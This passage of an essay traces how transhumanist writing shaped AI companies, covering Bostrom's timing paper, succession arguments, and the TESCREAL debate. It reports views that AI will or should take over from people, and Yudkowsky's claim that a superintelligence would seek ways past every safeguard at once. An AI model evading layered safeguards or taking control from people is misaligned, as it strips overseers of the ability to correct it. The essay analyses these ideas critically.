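He concludes that AI or AI-enhanced people will inevitably take over, and that people can choose to take pride in these successors as their offspring or view them with horror. This is very close to Moravec's position in *Mind Children*.

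The fourth premise needs qualifying. The cleverest people seldom run countries, though a gap in intelligence as large as the one between people and chimpanzees would probably be decisive. The first has exceptions, such as the treaty that saved the ozone layer. Even if all four are true, they show only that succession will happen. Sutton's case for welcoming it rests on the comparison with children, but parents who are proud of their children usually know something about them. Daniel Faggella, who writes and organises meetings about a "worthy successor", accepts this and wants people to work out which qualities, including consciousness, would make a successor worth having before anyone builds one.

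The disagreement has divided the founders too. Musk says that Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, called him a "speciesist" for putting people ahead of digital life, and that their quarrel was one of his reasons for starting OpenAI. Altman has looked for a middle position. In his 2017 essay "The Merge", he wrote that people would be "the first species ever to design our own descendants", and that merging with machines was probably their best chance of not being left behind.

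### Bostrom counts the living

Bostrom had done more than anyone except Yudkowsky to make people afraid of AI, but his two most recent works start from its benefits. Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, supposes that everything goes well and asks what people would do in a "solved world", where machines do every useful task better than people can. His examples go beyond paid work. A robot might soothe a baby better than its parent, and someone who runs to stay fit could take a pill instead. He compares this condition to that of a greyhound that has caught the mechanical lure, and calls it "post-instrumentality", meaning that people no longer need to do anything for the sake of something else.

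He answers that much would still be worth having, including pleasure, beauty, friendship and activities people enjoy for their own sake. People could also set themselves artificial purposes, as golfers do when they agree to hit a ball with a club instead of carrying it to the hole. Amodei briefly says much the same, noting that he enjoys cycling up mountains even though other people do it faster. Both replies are convincing about hobbies, but less so about a doctor or an engineer whose pride comes from being needed.

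Bostrom's working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) caused much more trouble. In it, he counts only the interests of people who are already alive, and compares humanity to a patient with a fatal heart disease who is considering a risky operation. Waiting is also harmful, because about 170,000 people die every day.

Suppose that people now alive have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would reduce everyone's yearly risk of dying to that of a healthy twenty-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone, then launching it gives people more years on average than never launching it when

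(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when *x* is below about 97 per cent.

The 97 per cent limit depends on the figure of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent. It also depends on people valuing a year in the distant future as much as next year. If they value each year 3 per cent less than the one before, the limit falls to about 44 per cent.

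People can also wait while researchers make the machine safer. The online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best waiting time for different starting risks, again treating all years of life as equally valuable.

| Yearly cut in the remaining risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once |
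| 1% | Launch at once | Launch at once | Launch at once | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Delays are short when safety improves quickly, because the work is soon done, and also when it hardly improves at all, because there is little to wait for. Bostrom's formula has another consequence that the table hides. Whenever some delay is worthwhile, it should end when the risk has fallen to

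(death rate now − death rate afterwards) ÷ (death rate now + rate of safety progress).

If safety improves by 10 per cent a year, the best choice under the model is to go ahead with a 19 per cent chance of killing everyone, whatever the risk was at the start.

The table overstates the case for hurrying because Bostrom's paper assumes too high a death rate. To give everyone a life expectancy of 40 more years, it supposes that 2.5 per cent of people die every year. About 170,000 people actually die each day, which is less than 0.8 per cent of the world's population a year, because most people are young or middle-aged and won't die for decades. With a death rate of 1 per cent, a starting risk of 50 per cent and the same rate of safety progress, the best delay rises from 9 years to 17, and the risk at launch falls from 19 per cent to 8, which many people would still refuse.

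Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, so he would develop the system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before using it widely. He prefers a pause by a company that is ahead of its rivals, because such a pause ends on its own when the rivals catch up. A government ban might push the work into military projects or become permanent. His plan relies on someone being willing to stop at the most profitable moment, and he notes that the leading companies are only months apart.

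Bostrom, who wrote "Astronomical Waste", had already said in 2003 that counting only the living would change the answer, so the paper, which calculates by how much, is less of a reversal than it looks. In a reply to readers under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he would not argue that this is the correct standard, and the paper leaves future generations for another time. Those limits are missing from the heading that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave his summary in his newsletter, *Import AI 445* (Clark, 2026): "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who had long admired Bostrom, attacks both the paper and Amodei's latest essay, calling the acceleration he sees in both "abhorrent". Bostrom told Levy, in *Nick Bostrom Has a Plan for Humanity’s ‘Big Retirement’*, that he was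 "a fretful optimist".

### Old friends disagree

On 9 January 2026, four veterans of the Extropians' mailing list debated the same choice online. They were Max More, Eliezer Yudkowsky, the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, and Natasha Vita-More, a designer and former president of the Extropy Institute. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) is an account of the debate by a writer who openly sides with the optimists.

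Max More argued that ageing is already killing everyone alive and that AGI could help to stop it, so not building AGI is the greater danger. He had made the same argument to Bill Joy in 2000. Yudkowsky answered that an AI could kill people without hating them, and that nobody understands how current systems work internally well enough to build a safe one. He now considers Friendly AI, the project he devoted his twenties to, a failure.

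They also disagreed about how much safety is enough. Yudkowsky's opponents favoured several imperfect safeguards, layered like slices of Swiss cheese so that each covers holes in the others. If five safeguards each miss one failure in ten, and they fail independently, only one failure in 100,000 gets through. But Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to look for ways past all the safeguards at once, so they would not fail independently. He proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be ready to bomb data centres in countries that broke the rules. He would consider the treaty a success even if it led to a conventional war, as long as humanity survived.

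"We're all good people. We've known each other for decades," Vita-More told the other three. "We're not aligned." The Mindplex writer found this reassuring, since people live with disagreement all the time and AIs could too. But the four have roughly equal power, and none of them could get rid of the others.

### Who decides?

In November 2026 the companies began to argue in public about whether people should hand control to AI, a question Moravec had thought competition would settle. On 25 November Axios reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. The report also cited earlier remarks by Amodei about turning life-critical decisions over to AI. Altman and Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, both argued publicly for keeping people in charge, without naming Anthropic.

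Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. According to Newsweek, Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, and said that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. He distinguished an AI that governs society from one that carries out a task, such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

Amodei's 2024 essay contains material for both sides. He wrote, "I don't think governments will (or should) turn over their economic policy" to an AI, and he did not want machines to replace judges. But when he discussed how people might live once their work was worth nothing, one possibility he raised was an economy in which AI systems hand out resources to people according to the systems' own judgement, which would ultimately derive from human values. This is a fair description of the Culture, though he offered it as a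 guess and said that every such arrangement had problems.

His distinction between governing and driving is clear at the extremes, but a society could cross from one to the other without voting on it. A hospital might let an AI choose treatments because patients live longer when it does. A ministry might let one draft the budget because its forecasts are better, until, some years later, no official understands the budget well enough to change it. Each step delegates a task and is easy to defend. Moravec described uploaded people giving up their humanity in the same way, through a series of sensible purchases.

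On 30 November Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They proposed that the AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. This plan would require rivals to hold back together, which Drexler and More had both told their readers not to expect.

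## How strong is the evidence that this literature shaped AI?

Altman and Amodei promise much of what Drexler and Moravec promised in the 1980s, but they could have reached these ideas on their own. People have always wanted to escape death and drudgery, and anyone who expects a very capable machine will probably expect it to help with both. There is good evidence that transhumanist books influenced particular founders, and readers of those books clearly supplied much of the vocabulary for arguing about AI's risks. There is far less evidence that the books affected how the technology works.

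### Four kinds of evidence

| Evidence | Example | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal testimony | Legg traces his forecast of human-level AI to Kurzweil's book | What a person believes changed his mind | Whether he would have changed it anyway |
| Shared membership | Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson all took part in the Extropians' discussions | That ideas could pass between them | Which ideas did, and in which direction |
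| Money | Thiel met Hassabis around the Singularity Summit and invested in DeepMind | That a project got help it might otherwise have lacked | Whether the investor shared the vision or wanted a profit |
| Repeated arguments | Amodei, like Drexler, expects AI to squeeze decades of research into years | That two people think alike | Whether the later one had read the earlier one |

Testimony is most useful when it is early and specific. About two years after reading Vinge's book, Yudkowsky named the page that had changed his plans. Altman credited Yudkowsky during a quarrel more than seven years after founding OpenAI.

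Shared membership means little without a comparison group. Suppose 60 per cent of AI company founders had read Moravec or Kurzweil. If 50 per cent of other Silicon Valley engineers of the same age had too, the books would explain very little. If only 5 per cent had, the connection would be striking, though some founders might have read the books because they already wanted to build AI. Most histories of this subject start with people who became important and work backwards, so they lack the comparison needed to distinguish these cases.

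A later argument that repeats an earlier one is the easiest evidence of influence to find, and the weakest. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said he had begun to fear AI partly because every copy of a digital mind can know what any one copy learns. Moravec had made the same point about robots a quarter of a century earlier. Hinton said he reached it by comparing digital computers with the low-power analogue ones he was trying to design. But he and Moravec had both worked at Carnegie Mellon University for about five years in the 1980s. Nobody could tell from the arguments alone whether one man influenced the other.

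### Donors and descendants

The best-documented case of one of these books influencing funding concerns nanotechnology. In *The Visioneers* (2012), the historian Patrick McCray calls O'Neill and Drexler "visioneers", by which he means people who imagine a transformed society, do detailed technical studies to show that it is possible, and then seek publicity and funds. Visioneers mostly worked outside the usual system of research grants, so they depended on rich admirers and small donors.

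John Walker, whose company Autodesk sold software for designing buildings and machines, took up Drexler's ideas after reading *Engines of Creation*. He also saw a business opportunity, since nobody could design a machine atom by atom without similar software for molecules. The Foresight Institute also got money from programmers. A typical donor had made two or three million dollars when his employer went public, and gave a few thousand. Mitch Kapor, another early donor, later bet against Kurzweil on the Turing test, so a donation doesn't show that the donor accepted the whole worldview.

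McCray also traces a working machine back to one of these hopes. James Bennett, a space enthusiast inspired partly by O'Neill, helped start a rocket company in 1985. Its motor technology eventually went into SpaceShipOne, which made the first privately funded human spaceflight in 2004. No part of a language model has a similar origin in the hopes for assemblers or uploading.

Christine Peterson, who co-founded Foresight with Drexler, thought software engineers liked nanotechnology because they expected it to give them the control over atoms that they already had over bits. If she was right, the influence ran both ways, because working with computers had prepared these readers to believe the books.

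In *Extropia's Children, Chapter 1*, the writer Jon Evans (2022) tells a much bolder story, which begins with a teenage Yudkowsky joining a mailing list in the 1990s and ends with effective altruism, the AI risk movement, several cults and Bitcoin. Yudkowsky's very long *Harry Potter* fan fiction later drew many readers to his ideas about reasoning.

For the AI risk movement, this account is largely right, because Yudkowsky and Bostrom did more than anyone to start it and both had been on the Extropians' list. It fits the other movements that met there less well, because some of them had started elsewhere. Effective altruism, which tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible, also descends from Peter Singer's 1972 essay on famine and from GiveWell, a charity evaluator that two former hedge-fund analysts founded in 2007. The cryptographer David Chaum was designing electronic cash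 in the early 1980s, before *Extropy* existed.

### The religious reading

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, looks for the origin of these hopes much further back. In *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci 2008), an article he developed into a 2010 book of the same name, he finds three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalypses in popular books about AI. The ancient writers felt like strangers in a corrupt world, longed for a new, heavenly one, and expected God to give the faithful purified bodies so that they could live in it. Similarly, Moravec and Kurzweil were frustrated by brains that learn slowly and then die, looked forward to intelligence spreading across the universe, and saw uploading as the way to take part.

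The parallel with the ancient texts works well for Moravec, who even thought future minds might bring back the dead, except on who is saved and why. In those texts God rewards the good, but in Moravec's future the efficient succeed through competition, and the people who compete gradually stop being human. The parallel fits Drexler less well, because he thought the danger and the promise were about equal and that the outcome depended on what people did.

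A likeness to religion doesn't make a forecast false. In H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914), atomic bombs destroy the great cities and the survivors set up a peaceful world government. The plot is an apocalypse followed by a heaven on earth. No such government has ever formed, but the forecast of atomic bombs came true 31 years later.

The novel also had a limited effect on the history of the bomb, by changing what one important physicist did with his knowledge. Leo Szilard read it in 1932 and thought of the nuclear chain reaction the following year. He arranged for the British government to keep his patent secret, and later explained that he knew from Wells what the idea could lead to. But the German chemists who discovered fission in 1938 were doing ordinary research on uranium, so the physics would have come without the novel.

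Adam Becker, an astrophysicist turned journalist, wrote the fullest recent attack on these hopes, *More Everything Forever* (2025). The book describes an "ideology of technological salvation," which holds that once people align AI, technology will take care of everything else. Becker thinks this leads believers to ignore physical limits and the political choices that go with them. The political scientist Henry Farrell agrees with much of this, and compares the AI companies to the alchemists who promised Renaissance monarchs gold and eternal youth.

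These hopes are older than the books of the 1980s, which counts against giving those books too much credit for them. In *More Everything Forever* (2025), a review of Becker on the netwars blog, the critic recalls a friend who was about eight when he first read, in science fiction, about living long enough to live forever. That would have been around 1940.

Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, also allows that the hopes may have been necessary. The sociologist Max Weber thought that Calvinists' fear of damnation made them work hard and save, which produced the capital that modern economies needed. Farrell suggests that the wish for eternal life may similarly have persuaded people to build AI models that would otherwise have looked too speculative and expensive, but he adds, "Perhaps not." His doubt is reasonable, because Weber's argument is also plausible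 and did badly when tested against a comparison group. The economist Davide Cantoni compared the growth of 272 Protestant and Catholic cities in the German lands over six centuries and found no advantage for the Protestant ones.

### The TESCREAL bundle

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in algorithms, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who used to belong to the movement, make the strongest claim of influence. In a 2024 paper they trace the pursuit of AGI to seven overlapping outlooks, which they call TESCREAL:

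- transhumanism
- Extropianism
- singularitarianism, the expectation of a Singularity
- cosmism, the wish to settle space and re-engineer the universe
- rationalism, here meaning the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing on how to reason well
- effective altruism
- longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future.

*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises Gebru and Torres's paper as a study of leading figures' writings, histories of eugenics, and reporting on who funds whom. Gebru and Torres conclude that these ideologies "drive the AGI race", even though many people who work on AGI don't hold them.

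There is strong evidence that these movements overlapped. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres explains that the acronym TESCREAL began as a way to avoid listing all of a person's affiliations each time they were mentioned. Bostrom, for example, was a transhumanist, took part in the Extropian movement, expected a Singularity, helped found longtermism and was close to the rationalists and effective altruists.

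The link to eugenics also has some basis. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of Britain's Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for a 1996 email to the Extropians' list in which he used a racial slur and wrote that Black people were less intelligent than white people. He called the email disgusting and repudiated it. Gebru and Torres argue that such attitudes are widespread in these communities, and point to leading figures who cite Charles Murray, known for his claims about race and IQ.

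The transhumanists answer that eugenics was terrible because governments forced it on people. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people. Max More, quoted in *How did transhumanism become the religion of the super-rich?*, wanted parents to choose their children's genes with no authoritarian government involved. Torres replies that even a voluntary programme would restrict freedom in practice. Parents might feel obliged to enhance a child because everyone else's children had an advantage, so the worry is reasonable, but it concerns genetics rather than AI.

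The step from eugenics to AGI is the weak part of the argument. Someone who wants people to be cleverer has no obvious reason to build a machine that makes human cleverness irrelevant. The two projects can even compete. Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop the race to superintelligence, and they see genetically enhanced people as a possible way to make superintelligence safe later. The old eugenicists' obsession with intelligence may help explain why these communities rank minds on a single scale, but companies have simpler reasons to want a machine that can do any job.

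Gebru's own memories also limit the claim. She told Truthdig's audience that more than ten years earlier, when she first met people who talked this way, they were "fringe" and had no part in driving the most widely used kinds of AI. She said they became impossible to avoid only later, once they controlled much of the funding. Torres, in *TESCREAL*, dates the movement's great influence in Silicon Valley from about 2015. By then neural networks had already taken over much of AI research.

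Gebru and Torres also argue that engineers can't properly test a system that is supposed to do everything, because nobody can list what it should and shouldn't do. This argument doesn't depend on whether transhumanists such as Max More influenced the system's builders.

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts that the people in the bundle share assumptions, including that human minds aren't unique and that intelligence should spread to the stars. But these assumptions only make their arguments with each other possible and don't settle them. Republicans and Democrats both believe in elections and free speech, and a medieval peasant might take them for one party. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI, while Andreessen thinks slowing it causes deaths. If "TESCREALism" causes both positions, it can't explain why someone holds one rather than the other.

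*Whose Safety?* (2026), which builds on Gebru and Torres's account, offers a partial answer. It argues that fear of an apocalypse has spurred people to build AGI first, rather than stopping them from building it. This fairly describes how OpenAI began, but it doesn't fit the present position of Yudkowsky or anyone else who wants nobody to build AGI.

The sociologist James Hughes and the researcher Eli Sennesh object from the left. In an essay on what they call the attack on TESCREAL, they say its critics treat very different philosophies as the work of a Silicon Valley cabal, as conspiracy theories do. They were still disputing the acronym two years later, on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025). The charge of conspiracy thinking is too strong, since the friendships, donations and shared offices are documented. But Hughes himself is a good counterexample to the critics' grouping,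 because he is a longtime transhumanist who wants technology to serve a more equal society.

An idea's origins can't show that it is wrong. Francis Galton coined the word "eugenics" and also introduced the statistical concept of correlation, which medical researchers use without sharing his views. The forum post *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology* makes a similar point about religion. It traces the critics' own talk of millenarianism to Christian debates of the early and mid-twentieth century, so if theological origins discredited an argument, they would discredit the critics' argument too. An idea's origins can still hint at where to look for inherited mistakes. For example, people checking an intelligence test for bias have good reason to know who designed the first ones.

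### Where neural networks came from

Extravagant hopes for thinking machines predate the transhumanist literature of the 1980s and 1990s. Warren McCulloch, a neurologist, and Walter Pitts, a logician, described networks of simplified neurons in 1943. Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist, built on their work with the perceptron, a learning machine funded by the US Navy. After a Navy press conference in 1958, *The New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the perceptron to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence.

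In October 1986, the year *Engines of Creation* came out, David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published the paper that made backpropagation widely known. The method calculates how much each connection in a network contributed to an error, so that a program can adjust them all together. Rumelhart was a psychologist, and Hinton wanted to understand the brain. By the late 1990s, a system that Yann LeCun and his colleagues had developed at Bell Labs was reading more than a tenth of the cheques written in the United States.

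The breakthrough came in 2012, when Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a competition to recognise objects in photographs. Their network, which they trained on two graphics cards made for video games, had an error rate of about 15 per cent, against 26 for the runner-up. In 2017, researchers at Google designed the transformer to improve machine translation, and today's language models are built on this type of network. Nobody needed to believe in uploading or the Singularity to do any of this work, though some of the researchers may have.

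The expectation that machines would surpass people is also older than the books. In a 1951 talk, Turing said that once machines began to think, they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers", and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. He mentioned Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose characters destroy their machines for fear of this. Good later described an intelligence explosion, and Vinge quoted him, so the literature of the 1980s and 1990s mainly spread an idea that already existed.

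The investment in AI also has ordinary explanations. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes Microsoft's $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023 as the largest strategic alliance the AI industry had seen. It treats AGI as a buzzword, ambitious enough to rally support and vague enough that people needn't agree on what it means. Microsoft's shareholders could support the partnership without sharing transhumanist hopes of living forever. But the ordinary explanation and the influence of transhumanist literature can both be true, because a company that promises a machine able to do every job can ask investors for far more than one that promises better translation.

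### What would have been different without the books?

Without this literature, the basic methods of AI would probably be the same, but people might have taken longer to use them on an enormous scale. OpenAI's language model GPT-3, published in 2020, was ten times as large as any earlier model of its type. Google had a fluent chatbot by 2021 but kept it from the public until after OpenAI had released ChatGPT. This suggests that a company founded to build AGI took risks that an established business avoided.

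Without OpenAI, the delay seems more likely to have been a few years than a few decades. Researchers at the Chinese company Baidu reported in 2017 that networks improve predictably with more data, and Amodei has said that he came to believe in larger networks while working on speech recognition there in 2014.

The books had more influence on the companies themselves. Hassabis would probably have worked on AI anyway, given his background in games and neuroscience. But few investors in 2010 wanted to fund a company with no product and a plan to build a general intelligence, and he found one who did through an event that Yudkowsky's institute ran. OpenAI's founders were reacting to Google's purchase of DeepMind and to Bostrom's warnings, and Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic might not exist in their present form if DeepMind had failed to find its first investors.

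Without this literature, other companies would still have funded much of AI's development. In December 2012 Hinton and his two students auctioned their new firm, which had no products, and Google won with a bid of $44 million. The other bidders were Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind. Three of the four bidders were large businesses that wanted the technology for search, speech and advertising, and most of them had not yet heard of the alignment problem.

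Without this literature, the debate about AI risk would have changed most. Mainstream scientists saw the problem early. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Science* that people who use a machine they can't easily interrupt had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. But neither he nor Good founded an institute, and for forty years hardly anyone made a career of the problem. Yudkowsky and Bostrom did, and they raised money so that others could. Even the phrase "artificial general intelligence" seems to have first appeared in a paper the physicist Mark Gubrud wrote for a 1997 Foresight Institute conference, some years before Legg suggested it to Goertzel.

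Transhumanist ideas have since reached governments. Farrell says that prominent people in the Biden administration expected something like Vinge's Singularity soon, and that this was the main reason the United States stopped selling China its most advanced AI chips. His evidence is private conversations, which nobody else can check. The official reasons in October 2022 were military, including the use of advanced computing to develop weapons. Officials could have believed both, but the military concern would have given them a reason to restrict sales even if they hadn't expected a Singularity.

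Fear of AI also influenced how AI was built. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Legg and Amodei, published a way to train a program on people's judgements about which of two attempts is better. A simulated figure learned to do a backflip from about 900 of these judgements. Others had tried similar methods, but several members of this team were working on it because they worried about machines with the wrong goals. OpenAI later used the method to turn a language model into ChatGPT, whose success set off a commercial race that many people who shared that worry now want to slow down.
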